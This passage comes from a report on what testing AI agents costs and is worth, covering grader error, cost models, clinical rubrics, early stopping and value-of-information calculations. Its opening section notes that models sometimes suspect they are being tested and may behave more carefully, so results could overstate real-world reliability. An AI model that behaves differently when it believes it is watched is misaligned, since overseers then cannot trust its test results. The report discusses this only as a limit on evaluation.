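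Graders can also raise false alarms, which matter more when real failures are rare. If 0.1% of runs contain a severe failure and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 10 of every 11 alarms are false. An expert should therefore read every flagged run, which is manageable because few runs are flagged.

Finally, an agent may behave differently if its model detects that it is being tested, and more clean runs can't correct for that. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. This suspicion may not change what they do, but if it makes them more careful, the 3/n limit holds only under test conditions, and the failure rate in real work could be higher.

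## What test suites cost to build and run, and ways to cut the cost

A team needs about 30,000 runs without a severe failure to support a claim that an agent fails severely in fewer than 0.01% of runs. At $1.84 a run, the average in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, those runs would cost about $55,000. If each run produced a clinical note and a clinician spent six minutes reading it, at $150 an hour, grading would add $450,000. Expert time can therefore cost much more than running the agent.

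### A cost model

A team pays for some parts of a test suite once and for others every time it tests a new version of its agent:

Total cost = S + mT + V × (mkR + U)

S is the cost of setting up the software that runs the tests. The suite has m tasks, and each costs T to build, including its grader. The team tests V versions and runs each task k times per version. Each run costs R, including grading. U is the cost of upkeep for each version, such as repairing broken tasks.

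Suppose the dependency-update agent's owners spend $4,000 on set-up and $6,000 on building 100 tasks at $60 each. Each version they test then costs $1,000 for five runs per task at $2 a run, plus $500 for upkeep. If they test a new version every month, the first year costs $28,000, of which $18,000 is for testing and upkeep. If they test only two versions that year, the total is $13,000, and $10,000 of it is the one-off cost of set-up and building tasks.

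The work of setting up and maintaining benchmarks is easy to underestimate. Before the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team built shared software for nine benchmarks, setting up one could take a person-week. Once the tests were running, a change to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds, and some providers switched to a different model under the same name without telling anyone.

### What Hyperscribe's tests cost

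*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what a clinical test suite cost to build. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing rubrics for 823 cases. At $100 an hour, their time cost $91,900, or about $112 per case. Extracting 736 real cases from recorded visits cost $317 in computing, and generating the other 87 with a language model cost $3.

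The team then tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, which wrote about 57,600 notes in total. Shah and colleagues put the computing cost at $15,000 for writing the notes and $10,000 for scoring them, or about 43 cents per note. Testing each further version costs about $3,600. Clinicians' time made up nearly 80% of the reported total cost, and the computing cost would exceed the cost of their time only after about 26 versions.

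The clinicians' rubrics were reusable because a language model could apply them to new notes. A rubric usually has about five criteria, and a note's score is the weighted share of them that it satisfies. Before accepting a rubric, the team had the model score the clinician's favourite and least favourite notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the favourite's lowest score was above the least favourite's highest. Grading by hand would have taken clinicians 823 hours for each version (8,230 notes at six minutes each), nearly as long as they spent on all the rubrics.

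Shah and colleagues report a cost of about $29.50 per rubric, calculated by dividing the cost of the clinicians' time by all 3,108 rubrics that passed the check. The benchmark uses only 1,646 of them, two per case, so each rubric in use cost about $56. A clinic that budgeted $59 per case for two rubrics could therefore run out of money about halfway through its cases.

Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, led and funded the study. The company could draw on its own customers' visits, and the published costs leave out its engineers' time. Another organisation would have to pay for access to visits and for engineering. The 736 real cases came from only 168 patients, so they are less informative than 736 unrelated visits. Extracting a case cost 43 cents, so spreading the cases over more patients might have made the results more precise for little extra money.

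### What it costs to run agents

The 21,730 runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks, generally with one run of each task per agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. To estimate pass^8, a team could instead run a random fifth of the tasks eight times and the rest once, which would cost about $96,000 based on the leaderboard's figures.

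The cost of running a benchmark varies so widely between agents that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. The leaderboard's team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on this benchmark because it expected the run to cost about $20,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower.

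The scaffold alone can change the price of running a test suite, because model providers charge for tokens (small pieces of text) and some scaffolds use many more than others. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three coding scaffolds on the same 50 tasks. Success rates ranged only from 38% to 50%, but the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

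The 40-fold gap is probably an overestimate. Goose's figures imply about 750 tokens per step with one of the models, which is very low for an agent that normally sends its model the growing history of the job at each step. The other two scaffolds' totals included text the provider had stored from earlier steps, which usually costs less. Some of the difference may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. The ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web is better evidence because it is measured in dollars, although the runs differed in model as well as scaffold.

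A team can also waste money on runs it has to throw away. The leaderboard's team finished testing one scaffold on τ-bench before discovering that the scaffold's built-in examples included tasks from the benchmark, which invalidated the results. Reading the scaffold's prompts and a few transcripts before paying for the full run would have been much cheaper.

### The labour behind coding suites

Unit tests grade coding tasks automatically, but people have to check the tests. To select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers did about 5,100 reviews, three for each problem they considered. If a review took 15 minutes and an engineer cost $100 an hour, the work would have cost about $127,000, or $255 per selected task. Both rates are guesses, but they show why expert checking can cost far more than running the benchmark once.

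A test suite needs further checking after it is finished. OpenAI's later audit took at least 828 more reviews and still found serious faults in 82 tasks. At the same hourly rate, the $60 per task in the dependency-update example would pay for 36 minutes of an engineer's time. That might be enough to adapt an old update and check it once, but not for three independent reviews.

Comparing agents with people adds labour. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research work, consists of 71 attempts by experts of up to eight hours each. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at $100 an hour.

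### Cheaper models and longer runs

In *The plunging price of thought*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate is based on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

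A team's bill for testing will usually fall more slowly, because the team wants to test the model it plans to deploy, which is often a new and expensive one. It may also give better agents longer jobs. On six of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, more accurate agents tended to use more tokens. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what three leading models cost on several benchmarks in June 2026. Dividing by the number of tasks gives the price of one run:

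| Task | Price of one run |
|---|---|
| Fixing a reported bug (SWE-bench Verified) | $1.43–$1.87 |
| Fixing a bug that involves images (SWE-bench Multimodal) | $1.24–$4.39 |
| Writing a software library from scratch (Commit0) | $1.19–$12.48 |

Running OpenAI's older o1 model on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce whole research papers, cost about $400 per paper. A company that moved its agent from single bug fixes to whole projects could therefore pay more per run even after prices fell sharply.

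TechRadar's *There is no reliable, economical one-size-fits-all model on the horizon* reports a forecast that AI costs will grow fivefold by 2028 as demand rises. The forecast covers AI spending in general, so it doesn't show how the price of a test will change.

Cheaper models don't reduce the cost of expert time. If Hyperscribe's computing costs fell 13-fold, a new version would cost under $300 to test, but another 823 cases would still need about $92,000 of clinicians' time. As runs become cheaper relative to tasks, the formula for repeats also gives a higher number of runs per task, which offsets some of the saving.

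### What each saving gives up

A team can cut costs by testing agents on fewer tasks, stopping runs early, using models in place of experts for some work, or reusing other people's results. Most of these methods are good for deciding which agent is better, but fewer can support a claim about how often an agent fails.

| Method | Saving | Can it support a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only mid-difficulty tasks | 44–70% fewer tasks | No, it preserves rankings only |
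| Stopping runs early | 13–26% fewer steps | No, scores shift by one or two points on average |
| Rubrics written by a model | Over 1,000 times cheaper per rubric | No, the evidence concerns rankings |
| A model grader checked by experts | Depends on how often they agree | Yes, for common failures |
| Reusing shared results | The whole cost of a repeated test | Only for the same agent and the same kind of work |

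### Testing only mid-difficulty tasks

A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help rank them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. The proposal draws on the theory of exam design, in which the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. This product is largest when p is one half.

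Ndzomga tried the rule on past results from eight benchmarks. On seven of them, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would cut the cost of testing by about the same share. The eighth, SciCode, had only four suitable tasks out of 65. The correlation between rankings from the shortened and full benchmarks, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. When tasks were chosen at random, it sometimes fell to 0.54.

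Predicting agents' full scores from a subset of tasks was much harder than predicting their rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the selected tasks explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the earlier data included similar agents, but only 65% when the new agent used a scaffold missing from that data. On Online Mind2Web, predictions for a new scaffold could be worse than giving every agent the average score. Ndzomga says the method is inappropriate for claims about absolute capability.

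For example, suppose half of the dependency-update agent's updates are routine, and it succeeds on 99% of those and 50% of the rest. Its overall success rate is about 75%, but a suite of mid-difficulty tasks would give 50%. A statistical adjustment could correct the average. The more serious problem is that the suite would contain no routine updates, so it would not reveal whether the agent occasionally corrupts data during them.

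The filter also depends on earlier results. Ndzomga recommends starting with full runs of five to ten agents, and closer to 15 for a stable choice of tasks. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a full run costs a median of $163 and the filter saves about $95 per run. A team that paid for ten full runs just to choose its tasks would have to test about 17 more agents to recover the money. Public benchmarks often have enough past results, but a company's private suite may not. The filter also has fewer tasks to choose from as an agent improves, because an agent that succeeds on 95% of updates leaves few in the middle band.

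### Stopping runs early

An agent may finish the important part of a job long before it stops. In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, a coding agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing it. Their method, EarlyEval, is meant to end such runs sooner. It uses two small statistical models, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Both check each step for signs such as repeated commands, error messages and test results. When either model's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

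The team trained and tested EarlyEval on more than 21,000 past runs by 75 agents. To predict each agent's results, they trained it only on runs by other agents. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Confidence needed to stop | Steps saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 43% | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 26% | 1.1 points |
| 97% | 17% | 0.6 points |

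At its 95% setting, EarlyEval stopped about a third of runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of them. This saved about 30% of tokens, which would cut the cost of a $760 pass by roughly $230. The ranking of the 16 agents hardly changed.

A shift of 1.1 points is smaller than the sampling error of a 500-task benchmark, but adding tasks doesn't reduce the shift, and it is larger for some agents than others. One agent lost 4.6 points on Terminal-Bench. EarlyEval's predictions of success were also much less reliable on that benchmark. When the agent's scaffold was new to EarlyEval, at most 77% of those predictions were correct at any useful setting.

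A bigger objection for a high-stakes agent is that a run stopped at step 23 can't show that the agent would have deleted a database at step 40. The owners of the dependency-update agent could use EarlyEval to compare prompts during development, but they should let every run finish when looking for severe failures. Shi and colleagues also recommend complete runs for final scores.

A team could combine early stopping with the mid-difficulty filter, but early stopping might save less on the tasks the filter keeps, because outcomes are probably hardest to predict early on tasks that about half of agents solve.

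### Rubrics written by a model

Clinicians' time was the largest cost in the Hyperscribe study, so the team also had OpenAI's o3 model write a rubric for each case. The 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or about two cents each. To test these rubrics, Shah and colleagues compared how different rubrics ranked the ten notes each version wrote for a case. They report a rank correlation, which the table converts into the approximate share of pairs of notes that two rubrics put in the same order. Random ordering would give 50%.

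| Rubrics compared | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' | 74–79% | 69–72% |
| A clinician's and the model's | 67–72% | 71–73% |

On the last three versions of Hyperscribe, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Hyperscribe was writing better notes by then, many with scores near 100%, so the notes being ranked hardly differed.

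Shah and colleagues acknowledge this effect but also say the model's rubrics improved. That is hard to reconcile with their method. The model wrote one rubric per case, and the costs include only 823 rubrics for all seven versions, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the rubrics catch the errors that matter most for safety. Two rubrics can rank ten notes in the same order even if neither mentions a drug allergy. Every criterion in these rubrics, whoever wrote it, adds points for something good, so a note with an invented dose loses nothing unless a criterion rewards getting that dose right. An average score of 95% doesn't mean that 5% of notes contain an error, or that the other 95% are safe.

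Model-written rubrics are still useful for detecting when a new version is worse, because wide coverage matters more for this than the exact score. The medical group could have clinicians write rubrics for 50 high-risk cases, such as visits with a new prescription or signs of an emergency, and have a model write them for 150 routine cases. At $56 per rubric, having a clinician write one for each high-risk case would cost about $2,800, compared with $11,200 for all 200 cases. The clinicians should also list errors that fail a note whatever its score.

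### Checking a model grader against experts

Grading runs against a rubric can be expensive even when a model does it. PaperBench splits the grading of 20 papers into 8,316 criteria, and running o1 as the agent cost about $8,000. Grading its work cost $1,320 with a small model and would have cost about $16,600 with o1, according to figures in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

A cheap grader may also be wrong. Hyperscribe's gave almost identical scores when it graded the same note twice, but it could have repeated the same mistakes. The way to find out is to have experts grade a random sample of the same runs. A team can then correct the model's result:

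Estimated rate = model's pass rate on all runs + (experts' pass rate − model's pass rate) on the sample

Suppose the clinical drafting agent writes 2,000 notes and 70% are acceptable. A model grades all of them for about 17 cents each, and clinicians grade a random 200 for $15 each. The table assumes that the model is too lenient as often as it is too strict.

| Model agrees with clinicians on | Standard error of the estimate | Notes clinicians would have to grade alone for the same precision |
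|---|---|---|
| 80% of notes | 3.2 points | 209 |
| 90% | 2.4 points | 378 |
| 98% | 1.4 points | 1,077 |

A grader that agrees with clinicians on 80% of notes saves them almost no work. At 90% agreement, the team spends about $3,300 on grading instead of $5,700, and at 98% it saves over $12,000. So before grading thousands of notes, the medical group should have clinicians spend a few hours checking how often the grader agrees with them.

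Unlike the other shortcuts, this one can estimate an absolute rate, because the experts' sample corrects the model's errors on average. The estimate's accuracy depends on the experts' judgement, and the method works poorly for rare failures. If clinicians find no severe errors in their 200 notes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the severe error rate. The model's ratings of the other 1,800 notes can lower that limit only if the team knows what share of severe errors the model detects.

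Planting known errors in test notes is a cheap way to measure the share of errors that a model misses when it checks them. Reading only the runs that a model has flagged can't measure this. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* searched transcripts automatically, then checked a sample of the flagged ones by hand. This showed how many of the flags were correct, but not how much bad behaviour the search had missed.

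### Sharing results

Several groups often pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because earlier groups published only an average score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that publishing full results in a common format would save more than all the technical shortcuts combined, even if only two groups used each expensive result. That may be true for researchers who use the same benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides such a format and a public collection of results, including the scaffold and the cost where contributors report them.

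Some of the other savings also depend on shared results. The mid-difficulty filter requires data on which agents solved which tasks, and EarlyEval requires complete transcripts. Ndzomga could study eight benchmarks only because their operators had published results for every task, which most operators don't do. The operator of a private suite can share scores without publishing the tasks, so sharing them doesn't put the answers into future training data.

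A deployer can use shared results to choose which models to test, but not to predict how its own agent will perform. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds, with 1 as complete agreement. The figure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reproducing scientific results, but only 0.15, with a wide margin of error, on Online Mind2Web. The medical group could use published scores to narrow ten models to three. It would then have to run those three in its own scaffold, on its own visits, and pay its clinicians to check the notes.

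## Calculating how much testing a deployment is worth

A team that can run anywhere from 100 to 1,000 tests needs to know what the extra results would be worth. It can calculate this using what decision theory calls the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing test results instead of before.

### Results are worth only what they change

Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for problems such as deciding whether to accept a batch of parts that may contain defects. The decision-maker lists the possible actions and the possible states of the world, estimates what each action would yield in each state, and gives each state a probability. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the true state before acting. Real tests are imperfect, so the expected value of their results is lower.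 The best number of tests is the one that maximizes this value minus the cost of testing.

An evaluation is worth nothing if the decision-maker would do the same thing whatever the result. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove this for a company that evaluates an agent it has already deployed. They also studied a real agent that interviews job applicants. Its owners received new findings about every two weeks for five months but updated the agent in production only three times. More evaluation would probably have helped them less than faster repairs, although they may have preferred to release changes in large batches. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends naming the decisions that depend on an evaluation before building it.

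Health economists use the same method to decide how many patients a trial should recruit. Each extra patient makes a health service less likely to adopt the worse treatment, but the improvement gets smaller as the trial grows. Recruitment should stop when the next patient's expected benefit no longer exceeds the cost. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to data from three finished British trials. A trial comparing surgery to a sling for upper-arm fractures would have needed an average of 73 pairs of patients instead of 125 if it could have stopped early. A trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke should have had 435 pairs instead of 95, which would have raised its expected net benefit by about 5%. In the other two trials, including the fracture trial, the best design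 improved on the original by less than 1%, so the original sizes were good enough.

### A coding agent near its break-even point

Suppose the software company extends the dependency-update agent to all its products, so that it makes 20,000 changes a year. Each change saves $20 of an engineer's time, and each failure costs $2,000. Setting the savings against the expected harm gives

Yearly gain = 20,000 × ($20 − $2,000 × failure rate)

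The break-even failure rate, at which the gain is zero, is 20/2,000, or 1%. The company should release the agent if its failure rate is lower than this and hold it back if it is higher.

From their experience with similar agents, the owners think there is a 70% chance that this one fails on 0.5% of changes and a 30% chance that it fails on 3%.

| | Good agent (0.5%) | Bad agent (3%) |
|---|---|---|
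| Probability before testing | 70% | 30% |
| Yearly gain if released | $200,000 | −$800,000 |
| Yearly gain if held back | $0 | $0 |

Releasing the agent untested would lose $100,000 on average (0.3 × $800,000 − 0.7 × $200,000). Without tests, the owners should therefore hold it back, even though it is probably good. If they knew for certain whether the agent was good, they would release it only if it was, for an average gain of $140,000 (0.7 × $200,000). Perfect information is therefore worth $140,000, and no amount of testing can be worth more.

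A test is one run on a new task and costs $50, including the task and the grading. The owners should release the agent once they are more than 80% sure it is good, because at 80% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × $200,000 = 0.2 × $800,000). They start with odds of 7 to 3 (2.33 to 1) that the agent is good and need odds above 4 to 1.

A failure is six times as likely from the bad agent as from the good one, so each failure divides the odds by six. A success is slightly more likely from the good agent (99.5% against 97%), so each success multiplies the odds by 1.0258. After 99 successes and one failure, the odds are

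2.33 × 1.0258⁹⁹ / 6 ≈ 4.8

and the owners can be 83% sure that the agent is good. With two failures they could be only 44% sure. If they run 100 tests, they should therefore release the agent after at most one failure.

The good agent has a 91% chance of passing this test and the bad agent 19%. The average gain is 0.7 × 91% × $200,000 − 0.3 × 19% × $800,000, or about $81,000 using the unrounded percentages. Subtracting $5,000 for the tests leaves a net value of $76,000. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tests.

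| Tests | Most failures allowed | Good agent released | Bad agent released | Average gain | Cost of tests | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Never release | 0% | 0% | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 91% | 19% | $81,000 | $5,000 | $76,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 92% | 6% | $115,000 | $10,000 | $105,000 |
| 400 | 5 | 98% | 2% | $133,000 | $20,000 | $113,000 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 99.9% | Under 0.1% | $140,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

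Twenty tests are worthless because even 20 successes would leave the owners less than 80% sure, so they would still hold the agent back. It takes 22 successes in a row to change their decision. The owners should therefore compare whole test plans, because judging one test at a time would suggest never starting.

Going from 100 tests to 400 costs $15,000 and adds about $52,000 to the average gain. Going from 400 to 1,000 costs another $30,000 and adds less than $7,000. Net value is highest at 350 to 400 tests, but running 300 or 500 would lower it by only about $2,000.

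Raiffa and Schlaifer give a shortcut for narrowing the search. Perfect information is worth $140,000, so the owners should never buy more than 2,800 tests. A plan with 100 tests provides $81,000 of that value, leaving $59,000 to gain, so they should never add more than about 1,190 tests. A plan with 400 tests leaves less than $7,000 to gain, enough to pay for at most about 140 more tests.

Testing also delays deployment. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, which plans a trial of a bladder test, counts the delay in acting on the results as a cost of research. For the coding agent, each month of delay would lose about a twelfth of the $133,000 average gain, or $11,000. Running 400 tests would still be better than running 100, even if it took a month longer.

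### How volume, loss and belief change the answer

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the $50 price.

| Case | Decision without tests | Value of perfect information | Best number of tests | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Hold back | $140,000 | 350–400 | $113,000 |
| 5,000 changes | Hold back | $35,000 | 200 | $19,000 |
| 2,000 changes | Hold back | $14,000 | 65 | $3,500 |
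| A failure costs $500 | Release | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| A failure costs $1,000 | Release | $60,000 | 275 | $39,000 |
| A failure costs $5,000 | Hold back | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 90% sure the agent is good | Release | $80,000 | 290 | $58,000 |

With 2,000 changes, the $4,000 cost of setting up the testing software would wipe out the net value. The owners would do better to hold the agent back from deployment or have an engineer approve each change.

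Higher stakes don't always justify more testing. If a failure costs $5,000, the break-even failure rate is 0.4%, so even the good agent loses money and no test result could justify a release. If a failure costs $500, the break-even rate is 4% and both agents are worth releasing. Tests are worth most when the decision is close. Perfect information would be worth $160,000 if the owners were 80% sure that the agent was good, but only $8,000 if they were 99% sure.

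The volume to use is the number of code changes the agent will make before the test results go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that, about five weeks after an evaluation, the interviewing agent's owners could no longer have told whether it had changed as much as it did in its biggest update. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. If the coding agent's results lasted five weeks, they would cover about 2,000 code changes, and 65 tests would be enough. If they lasted three months, they would cover 5,000 code changes and justify 200 tests.

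### Stopping when the decision is clear

A team can recalculate the value of more testing as results arrive. If the first 200 tests all succeed, the coding agent's owners can be 99.7% sure that it is good. Perfect information would then be worth only about $2,100, and only three or more failures in the next few dozen tests would change the decision, so the owners can stop testing.

Several 2026 papers apply this reasoning to machine learning. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) notes that stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would be worth less than the cost of the next observation. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) applies a similar limit to choosing between AI candidates. Its method collects another graded example only while another candidate could still overtake the current best and the possible improvement justifies the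 cost.

Other stopping rules are based only on the precision of the score, not on the decision it informs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the range of plausible scores is narrow enough. In nine trials with a target range of 5 percentage points, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. This saves a lot of testing for a team that wants a general picture of a model's ability, but a 5-point range could include failure rates of both 0.5% and 3%, which call for opposite decisions about the coding agent. The team could set a narrower range, but it would have to consider what the decision is worth to know how narrow the range should be.

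### When no affordable test can settle the question

Suppose the medical group is considering letting its drafting agent's notes and orders take effect without a signature. Reading and signing a note takes a clinician two minutes, which costs $5 at $150 an hour. If a severe harm costs $1 million, the break-even rate is five severe harms per million notes, or one a year at 200,000 notes a year.

By the rule of three, the group would need about 600,000 test notes without a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate is below break-even. Paying clinicians $15 to check each note would cost $9 million. Dropping the signature would save only $1 million a year, so even proof that the agent never causes severe harm would be worth no more than that. A budget of $1 million would pay for checking about 67,000 notes, and even if none had a severe error, the true rate could still be nine times break-even.

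A group willing to act on its best estimate, without 95% confidence, would need fewer notes. If it started by treating every error rate as equally likely, it would need about 200,000 clean notes, at a cost of $3 million. Settling the question by testing is too expensive with or without the 95% requirement.

The group can instead reduce the testing it needs by restricting what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose that 120,000 of the yearly notes contain no orders, and that a severe error in one costs $20,000 because another clinician can usually correct it before it hurts anyone. For these notes, the break-even error rate rises to one in 4,000, and 12,000 clean notes would be enough for 95% confidence. Checking those 12,000 would cost $180,000, and dropping the signature on all notes without orders would save $600,000 a year.

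For the 80,000 notes with orders, the group could make the agent's actions easier to reverse by holding each order for a few hours while software and a pharmacist check it. If these checks caught 90% of severe errors, the break-even rate would rise to 50 severe errors per million drafts. Showing that the agent meets that rate would still require checking 60,000 notes and finding no severe errors, which would cost $900,000. Dropping the signature would save at most $400,000 a year, so clinicians should keep signing these notes.

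| Unsigned notes | Yearly saving | Clean notes needed | Cost of checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | $1,000,000 | 600,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Notes without orders | $600,000 | 12,000 | $180,000 |
| Notes with orders, after a hold | $400,000 | 60,000 | $900,000 |

Testing a safeguard takes far fewer cases than testing the agent, because the team can plant the errors the safeguard is meant to catch. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, calculates that catching 29 out of 29 planted errors shows with 95% confidence that a safeguard catches at least 90% of such errors. Showing that it catches at least 95% takes 59 out of 59. These results apply only if the planted errors resemble real ones. The agent must also be unable to switch the safeguard off. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access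 as if it were untrusted.

Srivastava gives a similar example with an invented agent that pays refunds after a person approves them. A $140,000 pilot would appear to yield information worth $335,000. But the company's risk rules would forbid the planned expansion whatever the pilot found, so Srivastava recommends redesigning the agent's role before paying for a pilot. Because all the companies in the paper are invented, the paper shows how to do the calculation but not whether real companies that use it make better decisions.

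### Where the beliefs come from

One objection is that the owners made up the 70%. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept that the best number of tests depends heavily on such beliefs, and they hold the decision-maker responsible for choosing them carefully. They also argue that the usual alternative is no more objective, because statisticians treat conventional thresholds such as 5% and 95% with "superstitious awe".

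An owner's starting belief often doesn't change the decision once the test results are in. Owners who began 30% sure that the agent was good should release it if it fails at most four of 400 tests, while those who began 90% sure should allow six failures. The two groups would decide differently only if the agent failed five or six tests, which is unlikely because the good agent averages two failures in 400 tests and the bad one averages 12.

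A bigger weakness is that the calculation allows for only two failure rates. If the true rate were 1.5%, releasing the agent would lose $200,000 a year, but the agent would have a 44% chance of passing the 400-test plan. Owners can use a short computer program to include many possible rates, weighting each by how likely they think it is. They should at least check how often their plan would pass an agent whose failure rate is close to break-even.

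Starting beliefs matter most when a test finds no failures. After 300 notes without a failure, treating all failure rates as equally likely gives an estimate of about one failure in 300, but Raiffa and Schlaifer consider two other starting beliefs that give far lower estimates. A belief weighted towards the agent either never failing or always failing gives one in 30,000. A belief that includes a 49% chance that failure is impossible gives one in 2.3 million, and with that estimate the medical group could drop all signatures after 300 notes instead of 200,000. For very rare harms, the decision can depend almost entirely on what people believed before testing.

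### Putting a price on harm to patients

Giving an injury a dollar value, which some people object to, is similar to what public health services already do when they decide which treatments to fund. According to Flight and colleagues, the British health service usually considers a treatment cost-effective if it costs less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in good health.

Such prices can be unfair. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, a paper on planning HIV trials in East Africa, cites a World Health Organization program that ties the value of a health gain to a country's average income. The same injury then counts for less in a poor country than in a rich one, so the calculation could treat an agent's error rate as acceptable in Kenya but too high in the United States.

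Planners can measure the value of testing in units other than money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest, for example, the number of patients cured. *Determining sample size in a personalized randomized controlled (PRACTical) trial* compares trial sizes by how many bad outcomes the results would prevent. But *Value of Information* points out that to decide when to stop testing, a planner has to measure its benefits and costs on the same scale.

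The medical group could do the calculation in clinicians' time. Checking 600,000 notes at six minutes each would take 60,000 hours. Dropping signatures would save about 6,700 hours a year, so the checking would take about nine years of savings. The 600,000 figure still depends on valuing a severe harm at $1 million, or about 6,700 hours. At a fifth of that value, the group would need 120,000 clean notes, and checking them would still take almost two years of savings.

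The group still makes a trade-off if it refuses to put a price on harm. If it dropped signatures and one patient a year was severely harmed as a result, it would have accepted that harm in exchange for 6,700 hours of clinicians' time, even if nobody had done the calculation.

### Costs that fall on other people

The calculation can also be wrong if it leaves out harm to others. Suppose each of the coding agent's failures costs the company $2,000 and its customers another $3,000. At $5,000 per failure, even the good agent causes a net loss. A company that counted only its own costs would still release it, gaining $200,000 a year while 100 failures cost its customers $300,000.

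Zhang and Esposito's estimate for the interviewing agent has a gap of this kind, because it counts only applicants who complained. Someone who lost a job opportunity to a frozen video call may never have reported it. The company paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, and by September it was receiving about 428 fewer complaints a month than expected from earlier trends. If each complaint cost $100, the evaluation would need to have caused only 18% of the reduction to pay for itself. This calculation is a practical way to judge a budget when nobody knows how much evaluation improved the agent.

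Including other people's losses makes the total correct, but it doesn't give those people a say in the decision. Patients might reject a risk that is worthwhile on average if they bear the harm and the clinic gets the savings.

### Fixed limits on harm

One way to protect people who have no say is to set a limit that no benefit can override. In software testing, *From More to Better* (2026) describes guardrail evaluations, in which a rare but damaging failure can block a launch even if average quality has improved.

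Srivastava combines a fixed limit with the value of information. In one invented example, an agent handles 1,644 refund cases a day and the company accepts at most $300,000 a year in expected losses from unsafe refunds. The most profitable design, with automatic checks before payment, earns about $2.01 million a year after losses, but its expected losses of $333,000 exceed the limit. Cutting the volume to 1,400 cases a day reduces expected losses to $284,000 and profit to $1.71 million. Meeting the limit therefore reduces annual profit by about $300,000 to prevent $49,000 in expected losses. That makes sense only if the dollar figure understates the harm, for example because the harm falls on other people or because the loss estimates may be too low.

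A limit on the failure rate can also be expensive if it comes with a strict standard of proof. Suppose the coding agent's owners required 299 test runs without a failure, enough for 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of changes. Even the good agent would usually fail this test, so the plan's net value would be about $16,000 instead of $113,000. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* reports the argument that statistical significance is irrelevant to such choices and that only the average net benefit should count. But the strict rule protects against possibilities that the owners overlooked. An agent with a 1.5% failure rate would have about a 1% chance of passing, compared with 44% under the 400-test plan.

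A fixed limit doesn't make rare harm easier to measure. If the medical group ignored costs and allowed no more than one severe harm a year, it would still need 600,000 clean notes to show that the agent met the limit.

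## Dividing evaluation between release, limited use and monitoring

The medical group can't check 600,000 notes before release, but it can keep collecting evidence while clinicians use the agent and sign its drafts. A team therefore has to decide how much of its evaluation budget to save for after release.

### Why a small release limits the damage

If an agent turns out worse than expected, the damage depends on how widely people use it and how long they take to notice:

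Extra uncaught errors = actions a week × extra uncaught errors per action × weeks until someone notices

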